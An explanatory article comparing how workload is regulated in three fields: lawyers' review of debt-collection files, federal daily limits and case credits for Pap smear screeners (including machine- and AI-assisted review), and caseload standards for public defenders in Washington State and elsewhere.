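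The argument for certainty also applies to lawyers' review, and a time log would reveal less of a firm's confidential work than a lawyer's notes would. But a short review is only evidence that the lawyer did not consider the case, whereas too many calls can themselves be the harassment that the FDCPA forbids. A safe harbour of five minutes, for example, would also protect a lawyer who opened the file and left it unread. A presumption that the lawyer did not consider the case would avoid that problem if it applied only to reviews below the minimum. A firm whose lawyer spent four seconds would then have to show how else the lawyer knew what was in the file, which is close to the exception McNulty allowed.

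The CFPB is now less likely to bring new cases. News outlets widely reported that in 2025 its new leadership dropped many pending lawsuits and cut back enforcement. Debtors can still sue, as Bock did, but they may find it harder to show an injury in federal court because the Supreme Court tightened that requirement again in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021).

### How much weight the judges gave to time

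None of these judges set a minimum review time, and the appeals court in *Miller v. Wolpoff & Abramson* (2003), which McNulty also discussed, expressly declined to. The case went back for a trial, where evidence showed that two lawyers had handled at least 211 collection letters on the day one of them signed Miller's. In an eight-hour day, they could have spent about four and a half minutes on each letter. The lawyers still lost, because the one who signed had not opened Miller's file. The trial judge held that the signing lawyer should at least have read Miller's card agreement and the store's records of its own attempts to collect.

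A large caseload alone was not enough either. In *Richardson v. Midland Funding* (2013), one lawyer was counsel of record in about 11,668 other collection cases. The judge dismissed the claim because the plaintiff had not alleged enough about what the lawyer did or how the firm reviewed its files.

Time mattered most in *Bock*, where McNulty inferred from the four seconds that no inquiry could have taken place, but he also named the documents that nobody had read. He used time as evidence that a review had not happened, and nothing in his reasoning would let a firm prove that one had happened by showing that its lawyer spent longer.

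The outcomes of these cases did not correspond to review time. The collection lawyers in Miller's case had several minutes for each letter and lost, while Weltman's lawyers won without having to look at individual accounts. The judges cared more about what the debtor could reasonably infer from the document and whether the lawyers had done the work it implied.

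## The US federal limit of 100 Pap slides a day

Although the judges in the debt-collection cases declined to set a number of minutes for a lawyer's review, US federal law limits each person who screens Pap smears to 100 slides in 24 hours. In a Pap smear, a laboratory examines cells from the cervix for signs of cancer. If the screener, called a cytotechnologist, finds nothing abnormal, the laboratory usually reports a negative result without a doctor seeing the slide. The patient cannot tell how carefully the screener examined it.

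### From pay per slide to a federal cap

*Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) quotes the pathologist Ann Moriarty on the abuses before 1988, when some laboratories paid screeners by the case and some set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. A screener who reads 200 slides in an eight-hour day has at most 2.4 minutes for each. The Wall Street Journal exposed these "cut-rate Pap mills" in November 1987.

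California already barred laboratories from asking a screener to read more than 75 slides a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears*. But the law let screeners read more if they chose to, so many laboratories got round the limit by paying per slide, and a screener who needed the money could still rush. The Los Angeles Times' *Tarzana Lab to Lose Medi-Cal, Medicare for Cancer Tests* described laboratories where screeners read four times as many specimens as experts recommended.

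Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) in 1988, after several women with false negative results died of cervical cancer. Regulators began enforcing the law in September 1992, according to Reason's *A Woman's Worry* (1993). The magazine opposed the law and warned that deaths from cervical cancer, which had fallen by up to 80 per cent since the 1950s, might soon rise.

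### What the regulation requires

The cap is in 42 CFR 493.1274, the federal regulation on cytology, the study of cells. Its main requirements are:

- Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in any 24-hour period, counting all laboratories and employers together. This is an absolute maximum, and laboratories must not use it as a performance target.
- A person who examines 100 slides must take at least eight hours over them.
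- For a person who examines slides for less than eight hours, the limit is hours spent examining slides × 100 ÷ 8.
- The technical supervisor, the pathologist in charge, must set a personal limit for each screener according to performance, and reassess it at least every six months.
- The laboratory must record each person's limit, and the slides and hours of each person in each 24-hour period.
- A supervisor or an experienced screener must rescreen at least 10 per cent of the Pap cases that a screener called negative.

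A pathologist who examines a slide first must obey the same limits. If a patient has a new high-grade abnormality, the laboratory must also recheck her negative slides from the previous five years. A companion section of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Standard; Cytotechnologist responsibilities* (1992), requires screeners to document the slides they read for any other laboratory or employer, so the cap across employers relies on their own reports.

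Over an eight-hour day, 100 slides allow an average of 4.8 minutes each, or 12.5 slides an hour, so the cap is in effect also a minimum average review time. Under the pro-rata formula, a screener who works four hours may read at most 50 slides. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspects laboratories, gave Paxton the extreme example of a laboratory that handles one slide a year and can break the limit by screening it in four minutes.

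The number of slides a screener may read in a day depends on which hours count. In August 2026 New York's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), published proposed revisions to the state's standards that count only time spent examining slides, not breaks or other duties. The proposed text sets a limit of 80 gynecologic slides in a workday of at least eight hours, or six minutes each. California's limit is now also 80. Moriarty told Paxton that most screeners look at slides for no more than 6.5 or 7 hours of a full working day, so under the federal formula they may read only 81 to 87.

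No experiment produced the figure of 4.8 minutes per slide. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation by an official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives expert consensus as the basis for the 100-slide limit. Moriarty said the original numbers "were just decided upon without any scientific backing". Screeners' personal limits could correct for a crude national figure, but Bredt estimated that 95 to 99 per cent of screeners have theirs set at the maximum.

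### How machine-assisted slides came to count as half

In 2003 the FDA approved Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System. Its computer scans each slide and selects 22 small areas, called fields of view, for the screener to examine under the microscope (Faison, 2012). If those fields look normal and the sample is adequate, the screener can call the slide negative without looking at the rest. If something looks abnormal, the screener must examine the whole slide.

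The FDA set a maximum of 200 slides a day for this system and 170 for a competing one, FocalPoint, in 2008. According to Gutierrez, the limits came from the manufacturers' own workload studies, which recorded each screener's hours and slide count but not the time spent on each slide. The labels also did not make clear how to count a slide that a screener had viewed twice, first in selected fields and then in full. Inspectors from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which enforces CLIA, used one counting method, while inspectors from the College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, accepted up to 200 slides as long as the laboratory kept separate records for machine-assisted and manual screening.

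The FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload* settled the question in July 2010. It gave each type of review a case credit, a unit that counts a hard case as more than one and an easy case as one or less:

| What the screener examines | Counts as | Minutes implied | Most in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-selected fields only | 0.5 slide | 2.4 | 200 |
| The whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 | 100 |
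| Selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 | 66 |

The credits in a day may not exceed 100. Gagnon (2012) gives the formula:

**1.5 × (slides viewed both ways) + 0.5 × (fields only) + 1 × (whole slide only) ≤ 100**

In one FDA example, a screener reads 35 slides by hand, 60 in selected fields only, and 20 both ways. That makes 115 slides but only 95 credits.

A screener can reach 200 slides only on a day when no slide needs a full review. Each machine-assisted slide uses half a credit, and a full review adds a full credit more. If one slide in ten needs a full review, the average is 0.6 credits and the maximum falls to about 167 slides. If one in five does, the maximum is about 143. The rule was therefore stricter than the old allowance of 200, which had applied regardless of how many slides needed a full review.

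Some laboratories objected to counting the two reviews of a slide as 1.5 slides. They argued that a screener who has already studied the selected fields has a head start on the rest, so the two reviews should count as one slide. Bredt saw some merit in this. Flagging a doubtful slide also triples its count toward the daily limit, from 0.5 to 1.5. This gives a conscientious screener time for a full review, but it also gives a screener under pressure to finish a pile a reason to call the slide normal.

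Moriarty had heard rumours that some employers would treat the old 200-slide limit as a quota and keep screeners at work until they met it, though she knew of nobody who did. The FDA warned in 2010 that the maximum "should never be used as an expectation for daily productivity". It also complained that supervisors were failing to set personal limits.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later timed 102 screeners. Gutierrez reported that the median time for a full review roughly matched the 100-slide limit, but that basing the limit on slower screeners, at the 75th percentile, could require changing it. The timings measure how long screeners take, which may differ from how long they need to find abnormal cells.

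Gutierrez also proposed giving each screener personal credits, which the imaging system would calculate from that screener's speed over the previous two to four weeks. This would suit people who work well at different speeds, but it could also reward rushing, since a screener who rushed for a month would get smaller credits per slide and so a higher limit. Gutierrez partly guarded against this by suggesting that the credits stay within a range taken from the timing study.

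### Accuracy at higher workloads

The best-known evidence on speed is a 2010 study by Elsheikh and colleagues of screeners using the ThinPrep Imaging System. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes* reports that in this study, when screening time fell from 5 minutes a slide to 3.7, screeners found abnormalities in 8.3 per cent of slides, down from 10.4. False negatives, abnormal slides that a screener calls normal, rose from 3.8 to 7.0 per cent.

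Over eight hours, those speeds amount to 96 and about 130 slides, both fewer than the FDA's count allows. If one slide in ten needs a full review, slides average 0.6 credits, or 2.9 minutes, each. That is well below the 3.7 minutes at which false negatives had nearly doubled. A laboratory could therefore obey the federal limit and still have its screeners work at a speed associated in this study with many more missed abnormalities. But the study reportedly followed only three screeners, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

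According to Moriarty (2010), recent studies agreed that sensitivity, the share of abnormal slides that screeners catch, falls as volume rises. She argued for choosing a target sensitivity first and deriving the limit from it. If the target is 95 per cent and screeners achieve it at 40 slides a day, the limit should be 40. Speaking for a consortium of professional societies, Birdsong (2012) likewise asked federal advisers to reassess workload standards for automated imaging with a focus on sensitivity. Roberson (2012), speaking for a society of cytotechnologists, pointed out that the 100-slide limit predates automated screening and asked for flexibility as technology changes.

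The American Society of Cytopathology recommends an average of fewer than 70 slides a day and less than seven hours of Pap screening, according to the reference site PathologyOutlines. Seventy slides in seven hours would be six minutes each. The national limits below 100 that the site lists include 80 slides a day in Canada, 70 in Australia, 25 to 50 in Italy and 32 in the UK. These figures may not all be based on the same working hours or methods, but they are a reason to doubt that 100 is the natural limit of careful work.

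Rescreening can in principle catch a screener who works too fast, but only if the sample happens to contain a mistake, because it uses patients' ordinary slides rather than test cases planted with known errors. Suppose a screener reads 100 slides a day, of which 6 are abnormal, and misses 7 per cent of the abnormal ones. Over six months, or about 125 working days, a random tenth of the slides the screener called negative would contain about five missed abnormalities. If the screener missed 3.8 per cent, it would contain about three. A supervisor who reassesses limits every six months could easily mistake that difference for chance.

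Moriarty credits workload limits, along with rechecks and attention to abnormal rates, for much of the improvement in laboratories since 1988. The cap's effect is hard to isolate because, over the following two decades, laboratories also adopted liquid-based samples, computer imaging and tests for human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer.

### Slides that an AI system examines first

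Since 2024, US laboratories have been able to use Hologic's Genius Digital Diagnostics System, which replaces most work at the microscope with images on a monitor. A slide holds 5,000 to 100,000 cells. According to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, a neural network selects objects from the scanned slide and arranges them in a gallery of five rows of six images, with six more available in each row. The screener must review the whole gallery and can move to any other part of the scanned slide. If the diagnosis is uncertain, the screener should examine the glass slide.

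The FDA's 2010 alert covered only the two older imaging systems. For newer systems, CLIA requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions. The US label, Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), leaves individual limits to the technical supervisor and refers to a separate section on determining workload. Laboratories should check that section rather than assume that a slide reviewed through the AI gallery counts as half a slide.

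The label also reports a trial in which 12 pairs of screeners and pathologists at four laboratories reviewed 1,994 slides. They caught 81.5 per cent of slides with high-grade changes or cancer using Genius, compared with 74.0 per cent using an ordinary microscope. They also raised more false alarms with Genius, correctly clearing 94.8 per cent of the other slides, compared with 97.2 per cent by microscope. At one laboratory, however, sensitivity for low-grade changes or worse was lower with Genius, at 85.9 per cent compared with 93.1 per cent. Nearly half the slides in the trial were abnormal by design, so reviewers had more reason to stay alert than in routine work, where more than 90 per cent of slides are negative.

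*Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2025) measured the time the system saved at ProPath, a large laboratory in Dallas. Two pairs of screeners and pathologists each reviewed half of 1,500 consecutive cases, with Genius and with the older ThinPrep system, at least two weeks apart. Screeners averaged 64.8 seconds a case with Genius and 133.2 with ThinPrep. Times ran from the opening of a case to the diagnosis, and the averages exclude unusually long times.

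If a Genius slide counted as half a slide, the pro-rata formula would allow 25 an hour, but a screener spending 64.8 seconds on each could review about 55. Either the screener would have to slow down or the laboratory would need each slide to count as less than half.

Faster review did not clearly make the screening worse. Of the 87 cases the laboratory originally reported as abnormal, reviewers called 74 abnormal with Genius and 66 with the older system, a difference that could be due to chance. They agreed with 92.0 per cent of the original negative results with Genius, compared with 96.1 per cent with the older system. Some of the original results may have been wrong, so disagreement is not always an error. Two of the eight authors work for Hologic.

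The time saved at ProPath allowed fewer people to handle the same work. Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, examined 512,177 cases there from before and after the laboratory introduced Genius in August 2024. The total number of cases screened each day barely changed, but the average number of screeners fell from 10.4 to 8.1 and the cases per screener rose from 74.5 to 94.7. Of the eight screeners with consistent records, six averaged more than 100 cases a day afterwards, including one whose average had been 61.1 and rose to 122.5.

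Those averages do not show that anyone broke the federal limit, because they count cases, not credits. The data did not separate cases read with Genius from those read by microscope, so they cannot be used to calculate any screener's weighted total.

The share of cases with abnormal results rose from about 4.8 to 6.4 per cent after the change, whereas it fell in Elsheikh's study when screeners sped up. This suggests that good software can reduce the time a slide needs. The study does not establish how many cancers the screeners missed, because it compared diagnoses without following patients, and some of the extra abnormal results may be false alarms. More time with the gallery would not help a screener find an abnormal cell that the algorithm had left out of it, because the screener would have to look at the rest of the slide.

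### What inspectors have found

Bredt told Paxton that if an inspector finds that a screener exceeded the limit one day, the laboratory must rescreen every slide that person read that day. The laboratory must submit evidence of the rescreening before it can pass inspection. Rescreening makes a breach expensive and gives the affected patients' slides a second reading.

Bredt said he had "never, ever seen a lab that has caught someone screening too many slides". When he checked workload records with a calculator, he would find violations that completely surprised the laboratory. In his experience, the laboratories at fault either pushed their screeners hard or handled few slides and kept poor records. Staff checked that nobody had exceeded 100 slides in a day but did not calculate the lower limit for a short shift.

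Federal inspection reports from later years describe similar gaps. The April *Statement of Deficiencies* (2019) cites a laboratory for failing to follow its own procedures for setting, reassessing and pro-rating limits and for recording slides and hours. The March *Statement of Deficiencies* (2024) describes another laboratory that did not keep the required records of slides and hours, although its own policy called for them. The June *Statement of Deficiencies* (2024) describes a laboratory that had no written policy for pro-rating the limit or for recording slides and hours.

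These reports concern individual laboratories and give no national rate of violations. They cite missing procedures and records but don't show that anyone screened too fast. But without a record of hours, nobody can apply the pro-rata formula. A screener who read 60 slides in two hours would appear well under the limit of 100, although the limit for that shift was 25.

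## Caseload limits for public defenders

Like the 100-slide limit, the best-known caseload limit for public defenders began as expert opinion. Public defenders are lawyers the government pays to represent people charged with crimes who cannot afford a lawyer. In 1972 a group of men met at a hotel near San Diego to draft standards for a national commission on criminal justice. They first sketched their plan on a cocktail napkin, according to ABA Journal's *Data-based study offers assignment standards for public defenders*. In 1973 the commission adopted their annual limits for each public defender of 150 felonies, 400 misdemeanours, 200 juvenile cases or 25 appeals.

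Stephen Hanlon, a St Louis lawyer who has long campaigned for better workload standards, told the ABA Journal that the original text was "informed by no data and no methodology". Even so, New York adopted the felony and misdemeanour limits for New York City in 2010, and Washington State used both in its 2012 standards.

### From hours to cases

A caseload limit for lawyers rests on a division:

**cases per year = hours available for casework in a year ÷ average hours per case**

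A lawyer who works 40 hours a week all year has 2,080 hours. The 1973 limits leave just under 14 of those hours for each felony, or 5.2 for each misdemeanour. Nobody had measured whether that was enough. The limits also put every felony in one category, so a lawyer could comply with 150 murder cases or 150 minor thefts.

The National Public Defense Workload Study (2023) tried to fix both problems. Researchers from the RAND Corporation, the National Center for State Courts and the American Bar Association (ABA) reviewed state studies from 2005 to 2022, then asked 33 experienced defence lawyers how many hours a lawyer should spend on each type of case to represent the client competently, which may be far more than lawyers now spend. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see how the group answered, discuss the differences and estimate again until they roughly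 agree.

| Type of case | Hours per case, 2023 | Cases a year, 2023 | Cases a year, median of state studies | Cases a year, 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felony, possible life without parole | 286 | 7 | 8 | 150 |
| Murder | 248 | 8 | 7 | 150 |
| Serious sex felony | 167 | 12 | 13 | 150 |
| Other serious felony | 99 | 21 | 27 | 150 |
| Mid-level felony | 57 | 36 | 30 | 150 |
| Low-level felony | 35 | 59 | 84 | 150 |
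| Serious drink-driving | 33 | 63 | 83 | none |
| Minor drink-driving | 19 | 109 | 171 | none |
| Serious misdemeanour | 22.3 | 93 | 100 | 400 |
| Minor misdemeanour | 13.8 | 150 | 260 | 400 |
| Probation or parole violation | 13.5 | 154 | 346 | none |

The national panel allowed a lawyer slightly more murder cases and mid-level felonies than the median state study did. It differed most on minor cases, allowing less than half as many probation and parole violations.

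These limits assume that a lawyer spends all 2,080 hours on cases, with no time for holidays, training or administration, so realistic limits would be lower.

### How far to trust an expert panel

A panel of defence lawyers has an interest in giving a high estimate of its own profession's workload, and the county officials who would have to pay for the extra hours do not get a vote. Basing the limit on lawyers' time records instead would mostly confirm the existing workload, because a lawyer with 150 felony cases a year cannot spend 57 hours on each. The timings of Pap-smear screeners had the same weakness.

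Records of lawyers' time often do not exist. Most Idaho counties had not tracked it, so officials knew how many cases a lawyer carried each year but not how long the lawyer spent on any of them, according to the *Idaho Public Defense Workload Study*. In North Carolina, researchers started with time records, then adjusted the results based on visits to five public defender offices, Delphi panels, and a survey about whether lawyers had enough time.

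Some defenders were also wary of the method. In the National Association for Public Defense's *Should Indigent Defense Providers Care About Workload Studies?*, a writer recalls attending a 2014 conference on Delphi studies as a sceptic. Colorado's defender office had used workload studies since 1996, and the writer distrusted a "new-fangled methodology" led by accountants and the ABA. Hanlon, who criticised the 1973 figures, was the ABA's main representative in that work and so a leading advocate of the replacement.

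*Indigent Defense Reforms in Brooklyn, New York* (Labriola, Farley and colleagues, 2015) provides the most useful check on a panel's numbers. The researchers ran Delphi groups with ten lawyers from each of Brooklyn's two defender organisations. The lawyers voted in secret, discussed the results and voted again. Their combined averages were 29 hours for a felony and 6 for a misdemeanour.

Those hours are hard to reconcile with the lawyers' workload. Brooklyn's courts received 14,323 felonies and 71,343 misdemeanours in 2013, and the two organisations handled about 90 per cent of criminal cases. If each case had taken the panels' average time, the 282 lawyers they employed in 2014 would each have needed to work about 2,700 hours a year, or 52 hours a week with no holiday. Many of the lawyers reported long hours. But in a survey of 246 of them, for each of 53 duties, at least 65 per cent said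 they frequently or nearly always had enough time in a normal week. Either the panels overestimated the hours, or lawyers had become used to doing less than they thought a case needed.

The two groups' answers barely differed, but this may not show that the estimates are reliable, because both groups started from the same list of hours, taken from a Massachusetts study, and may have stayed close to it. Labriola and colleagues called the method "highly imprecise" and advised readers to use the numbers mainly to compare one type of case with another. By comparing case types, the panels still found a fault in the 1973 figures, which set a felony at 2.67 times as much work as a misdemeanour. The Brooklyn lawyers put the ratio at 4.8.

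An office can share work fairly if it knows how much work each type of case takes relative to the others, but setting a cap requires the actual hours. If the estimate is too low, clients get hurried lawyers, and if it is too high, the office turns away clients it could have represented properly. Even an accurate count may include time that does nothing for the client. One group of Brooklyn lawyers estimated 50 hours for a drink-driving case and generally agreed that half of it was spent waiting in court. Faster courtrooms would free some of that time, with no need to hire anyone.

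### Washington State's case credits

Washington is the clearest example of a state turning the new estimates into binding limits. After the national study appeared, its Supreme Court asked the state bar association for advice, and in March 2024 the association recommended much lower limits. On 9 June 2025 the court ordered a new maximum of 47 felony or 120 misdemeanour case credits in any 12 months, from 1 January 2026. The order kept the limit for civil commitment cases (involuntary psychiatric treatment) at 250 but changed the unit to case credits.

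The new limits match the national panel's hours for the least serious cases if a lawyer has about 1,650 hours a year for casework. At the panel's 35 hours each, 47 low-level felonies take 1,645 hours, and at 13.8 hours each, 120 minor misdemeanours take 1,656.

Press reports differ on the misdemeanour limits. TVW's *Caseload cuts aim to fix public defense but raise staffing cost questions* (2026) gives the new limit as 150, but the Washington Supreme Court's order sets it at 120. The Daily Herald's *Washington's Supreme Court slashes public defender caseload limits* gives the old limit as 400. The court's *Adoption of Amendments to the Standards for Indigent Defense* (2025), which marks the deleted text, shows that the old limit was 300, or 400 in places that did not weight their cases.

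Local governments have up to ten years to comply, but each year they must cut the limit by at least 10 per cent of the gap between the old and new standards. The court calculated this as 10.3 felony credits and 18 misdemeanour credits a year in its clarifying order of 5 November 2025, *In the Matter of the Standards for Indigent Defense Implementation*. At the slowest permitted pace, the felony limit falls from 150 to 139.7 after one cut, 98.5 after five and 47 after ten. A county whose lawyers already handle only 100 felonies may not raise their caseloads to 139.7. The arithmetic was confusing enough that MRSC, which advises local governments in the state, had to correct the example in its own guidance.

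Washington weights case credits by the work each case takes, as the FDA does for Pap slides. Katrin Johnson of the Washington State Office of Public Defense compared the weighting to handing out backpacks filled with either feathers or bricks, TVW reported. The court lets local governments base the weights on the national study. If a low-level felony at 35 hours counts as one credit, a mid-level felony at 57 hours would be about 1.6 credits and a murder about 7. A lawyer could then take two murders, ten mid-level felonies and 17 low-level ones in a year, totaling 47 credits.

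Weighting is optional, and a local government that wants it must adopt and publish a written system and file it with the state. Without such a system, every case counts as one. A county short of lawyers may therefore benefit from not weighting cases, because a murder then takes up one forty-seventh of a lawyer's annual limit instead of about a seventh. The standards partly guard against this by calling for a lower maximum when a lawyer has an unusually demanding mix of cases, but they include no figure for the reduction.

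The court suggests that some cases, such as minor charges that a local court routinely diverts from prosecution, might also count as less than one credit, but no less than a third. A lawyer who handled only these cases at the minimum weight could take 360 a year within a limit of 120 credits, more than the old limit of 300 cases. That may be reasonable if the cases really are quick, but the court warns that many cases of this sort take significant work and should keep their full weight.

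The criminal limits count new cases over a year, so they do not control how many a lawyer has open at once. A lawyer who takes 47 felonies a year will have about 35 open if each lasts nine months, but about 70 if each lasts eighteen. The court tells lawyers to consider their open cases before accepting new ones. For lawyers who represent families in child-welfare proceedings, it caps open work at 45 clients or 60 cases from July 2026, falling to 35 clients or 40 cases in July 2028.

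### *In re Detention of M.E. and R.S.*

The Washington Supreme Court's decision in *In the Matter of the Detention of M.E.*, written by Justice Yu and issued on 19 March 2026, settled whether the limits were binding. The dispute began in 2024, before the new standards, and concerned people facing involuntary psychiatric treatment in King County, which includes Seattle. They have a right to a lawyer, and the county's Department of Public Defense was solely responsible for providing one. The limit was 250 commitment cases per lawyer per year, an average of 20.8 a month.

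The department had 14 staff lawyers and two supervisors in its commitment unit. From July 2023 to June 2024 it received about 4,901 cases, which would have required more than 19 lawyers to handle within the limit. It had money to hire more lawyers but could not find them. Three private lawyers together took 55 additional cases a month. Even if they had done so all year, they and the staff lawyers could have handled only 4,160 cases within the limit, leaving about 740 without a lawyer.

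In late May 2024 the department told the trial court that it would assign no more lawyers until June unless ordered to. The court ordered it to provide lawyers in 43 waiting cases, and the department complied. The court issued more orders in June and July, including those for the patients M.E. and R.S., and the department appealed. Fairfax Hospital, which had petitioned for M.E.'s commitment, argued that the limits were only guidelines because the standards were worded to say a caseload "should not exceed" them.

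Yu held that the limits are mandatory and that courts have no authority to order a lawyer or an agency to exceed them. Her main reasons were practical:

- Lawyers must certify to the courts that they comply, which they could not honestly do if a judge could order them over the limit.
- The limits exist so that each client gets enough of the lawyer's time, and orders to exceed them would defeat that purpose.
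- An overloaded lawyer may have to choose which clients to neglect, which creates a conflict of interest between them.

She also cited a Wyoming decision for the principle that a lawyer may seek relief from an excessive caseload before a client is harmed.

The department nevertheless lost its appeal against the orders to provide lawyers. The trial judge had let the department choose the lawyer and set that lawyer's caseload, so Yu concluded that the judge had not ordered anyone to exceed the limit. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *In Re Detention of ME* (2025) had argued that the order did force cases on lawyers whose caseloads were already full. The ruling treats the lawyer's limit and the agency's duty as separate obligations, which works as long as the agency can find another lawyer. The opinion does not identify who took the 43 cases in May.

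Fairfax also challenged the department's numbers. It said the department had given too little detail about individual lawyers' caseloads, objected to how it counted cases, and noted that prosecutors handled their side of the same cases with fewer lawyers. Yu held that the trial judge could rely on the department's undisputed sworn statements. A Washington court rule forbids judges to monitor public defenders' caseloads. The rule protects defence lawyers from pressure by the judges they appear before, but it also prevents a judge, who must respect the limit, from checking whether a lawyer has reached it.

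The ruling does not make a breach of the limit automatic proof of ineffective assistance, the legal term for representation so poor that it violates the right to a lawyer. Both sides agreed that it is not automatic proof, though a breach may be evidence in an individual case. The court did not decide whether a lawyer below the limit may refuse more cases because the existing ones take too much time.

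### When judges look beyond the count

In *Wilbur v. City of Mount Vernon* (2013), an earlier case from the same state, a federal judge considered two small cities that had paid two part-time lawyers under a flat-fee contract to defend people accused of misdemeanours. Each lawyer is commonly reported to have handled about 1,000 cases a year, which would leave even a full-time lawyer roughly two hours per case. The judge held that the cities had violated defendants' right to a lawyer because the lawyers rarely spoke to clients in private, investigated the charges or did more than pass on plea offers. He ordered the cities to hire a supervisor to check the quality of representation, but is not known to have set a fixed caseload limit.

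The high caseload in *Wilbur* helped explain the poor representation, much as the four-second review supported Judge McNulty's conclusion in *Bock*. But the remedy required someone to look at the work. A supervisor who reads files can discover that a lawyer with only 100 cases never talks to clients, which wouldn't show up in a caseload count.

The ACLU of Southern California has brought similar cases. It says that in 2020 it settled a lawsuit against California and Fresno County that was based partly on excessive caseloads. In its lawsuit over Kern County, the group alleges that tens of thousands of people pleaded guilty without speaking to a lawyer at all. The average time a public defender spends on a case would be irrelevant to those defendants.

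### When there are too few lawyers

Washington's counties object that they have neither the money nor the lawyers to meet the new limits. A county whose lawyers each handled 150 unweighted felonies would need 3.2 times as many lawyers to bring them down to 47. Most counties probably need a smaller increase, since few would have every lawyer at the old maximum. According to The Daily Herald, the state budget provided only $20 million, about 6 per cent of the counties' public defence costs, which implies that those costs are roughly $330 million a year. The Washington State Office of Public Defense faces the same problem with family cases, and in *Implementing Parents Representation Caseload Standards* (2025) it asks the legislature for money to meet those limits.

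King County's experience shows that money may not be enough to fix a shortage of public defenders, at least at first. Inexperienced hires also add less capacity, because Washington limits lawyers with less than six months' criminal defence experience to two-thirds of a full caseload. The shortage may ease with time. Fairfax told the court that the department had recruited successfully in autumn 2025.

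When an office reaches its limit and cannot hire, the limit protects the time its lawyers have for existing clients, but the next defendant must wait. If the 14 staff lawyers in King County had shared all 4,901 commitment cases, each would have had 350 cases and less than six hours per case, compared with 8.3 hours at the limit. For a person held in a psychiatric hospital or a jail, a few weeks without a lawyer can be worse than having one with too little time. The parties in *M.E.* discussed appointing private lawyers, bringing the agencies together or dismissing cases, but the court declined to choose a remedy.

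Thousands of people charged with crimes in Oregon have gone without a lawyer in recent years. The usual explanations for the shortage are contract limits on caseloads, lawyers leaving public defence, and poor management by the state. A 2022 study for the ABA, which also used the Delphi method, reportedly estimated that Oregon had only 31 per cent of the defence lawyers it needed. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld an order to release people from jail if the state did not provide them with a lawyer within seven days. In early 2026 the state's supreme court reportedly went further and required courts to dismiss charges after a longer wait, although prosecutors could refile them.

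Releases and dismissals burden the government that caused the shortage, but they also affect victims and public safety. Prosecutors could reduce defenders' caseloads by filing fewer minor charges. By the 2023 panel's figures, dropping four minor misdemeanours frees about enough lawyer time for one mid-level felony.

### How lawyers can meet the limit on paper

In Washington, the main evidence that a lawyer has kept to the caseload limit is the lawyer's own certificate. The Washington Supreme Court requires appointed lawyers to certify that they limit their cases to the required number and mix. They must file the certificate in every criminal, juvenile offender and civil commitment case, and every three months with each court or appointing authority. A false statement breaches a lawyer's duty of honesty to the court, which is a serious deterrent, but the judge checks only that the lawyer has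 filed the certificate. Under the standards, defence administrators and the state defence office "should" check caseload reports, but they are not required to.

Private work is the easiest thing for public defenders to leave out of their certificates. Many of them are private lawyers on contract, whose caseload limit depends on the share of their time that goes to public cases. They report that share on the certificate as an approximate percentage. A lawyer who writes 80 per cent may take 37.6 felony credits, but if private clients actually take up half the lawyer's time, the limit should be 23.5. Comparing the certificate with the court's list of appointments would not reveal the error, because the court has no record of the private cases.

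The definition of a case also leaves room for dispute. Washington counts each court filing that names a defendant as one case, but its lower courts can treat several citations from the same incident as one. Under the old standards, a guilty plea at a defendant's first court appearance "may" count as a case, which the new standards changed to "must". The old wording allowed a lawyer to represent many people pleading guilty at their first appearance without adding to the official caseload. In New York City, more than half of misdemeanours end at that first appearance, so this choice alone can greatly change a caseload.

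Flat fees cause trouble even when the count is accurate. A Pennsylvania defence lawyer, writing in the magazine For the Defense, described a case in which a $750 fee cap came to $15 an hour before office costs. The writer believed that most competent lawyers refused such work and that those who accepted it had an incentive to do as little as possible. Policymakers had replied that drug cases don't take much of a lawyer's time, and the writer now cites the national panel's figure of 57 hours in response.

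A caseload cap alone could make this worse. At $750 a case, 150 felonies a year bring in $112,500 and 47 bring in $35,250, before rent and staff. A lawyer held to the cap would have to find private work, leave public defence or cheat. *California Public Defense Workloads and Staffing* (Brink, Charles and colleagues, 2025) recommends that California ban flat-fee contracts as well as adopt the 2023 workload standards. Brink was also an author of the national study.

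None of this measures how often lawyers evade the limits. The Washington State Bar Association's *Defense Standards* explains that state law requires counties and cities to adopt defence standards even if they use contractors, so Washington's contract lawyers can't use their contractor status as an excuse.

### What changed in Brooklyn

New York State provided extra funding as it phased in New York City's limits of 150 felonies or 400 misdemeanours from 2010 to 2014. By the 2015 financial year, it was adding $55.6 million to the city's $157.9 million for defender organisations. In Brooklyn, the number of cases hardly changed between 2009 and 2014, while the borough's two defender organisations grew from 196 lawyers to 282. Labriola and colleagues calculated that the average caseload fell by 29 per cent, from the equivalent of 505 misdemeanours per lawyer to 358.

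The limit of 400 applied to each organisation's average, so an individual lawyer could exceed it if colleagues had fewer cases. Both organisations complied by 2013.

Lawyers told the researchers that they had more time to meet clients, read evidence and prepare for trial. Referrals to immigration lawyers, which matter because a conviction can lead to deportation, tripled from 417 in 2009 to 1,250 in 2013. Most of the senior judges in a focus group also thought representation had improved, but they gave much of the credit to social workers, immigration specialists and money for challenging scientific evidence. The organisations had nearly doubled their investigators and other support staff over the same period, so nobody can separate the effect of smaller caseloads from the effect of more help.

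About a third of the lawyers surveyed said they still seldom or almost never had enough time to meet clients in custody, examine physical evidence or visit the scene of the alleged crime. The hiring had also left both organisations with younger and less experienced lawyers, who needed more training and supervision.

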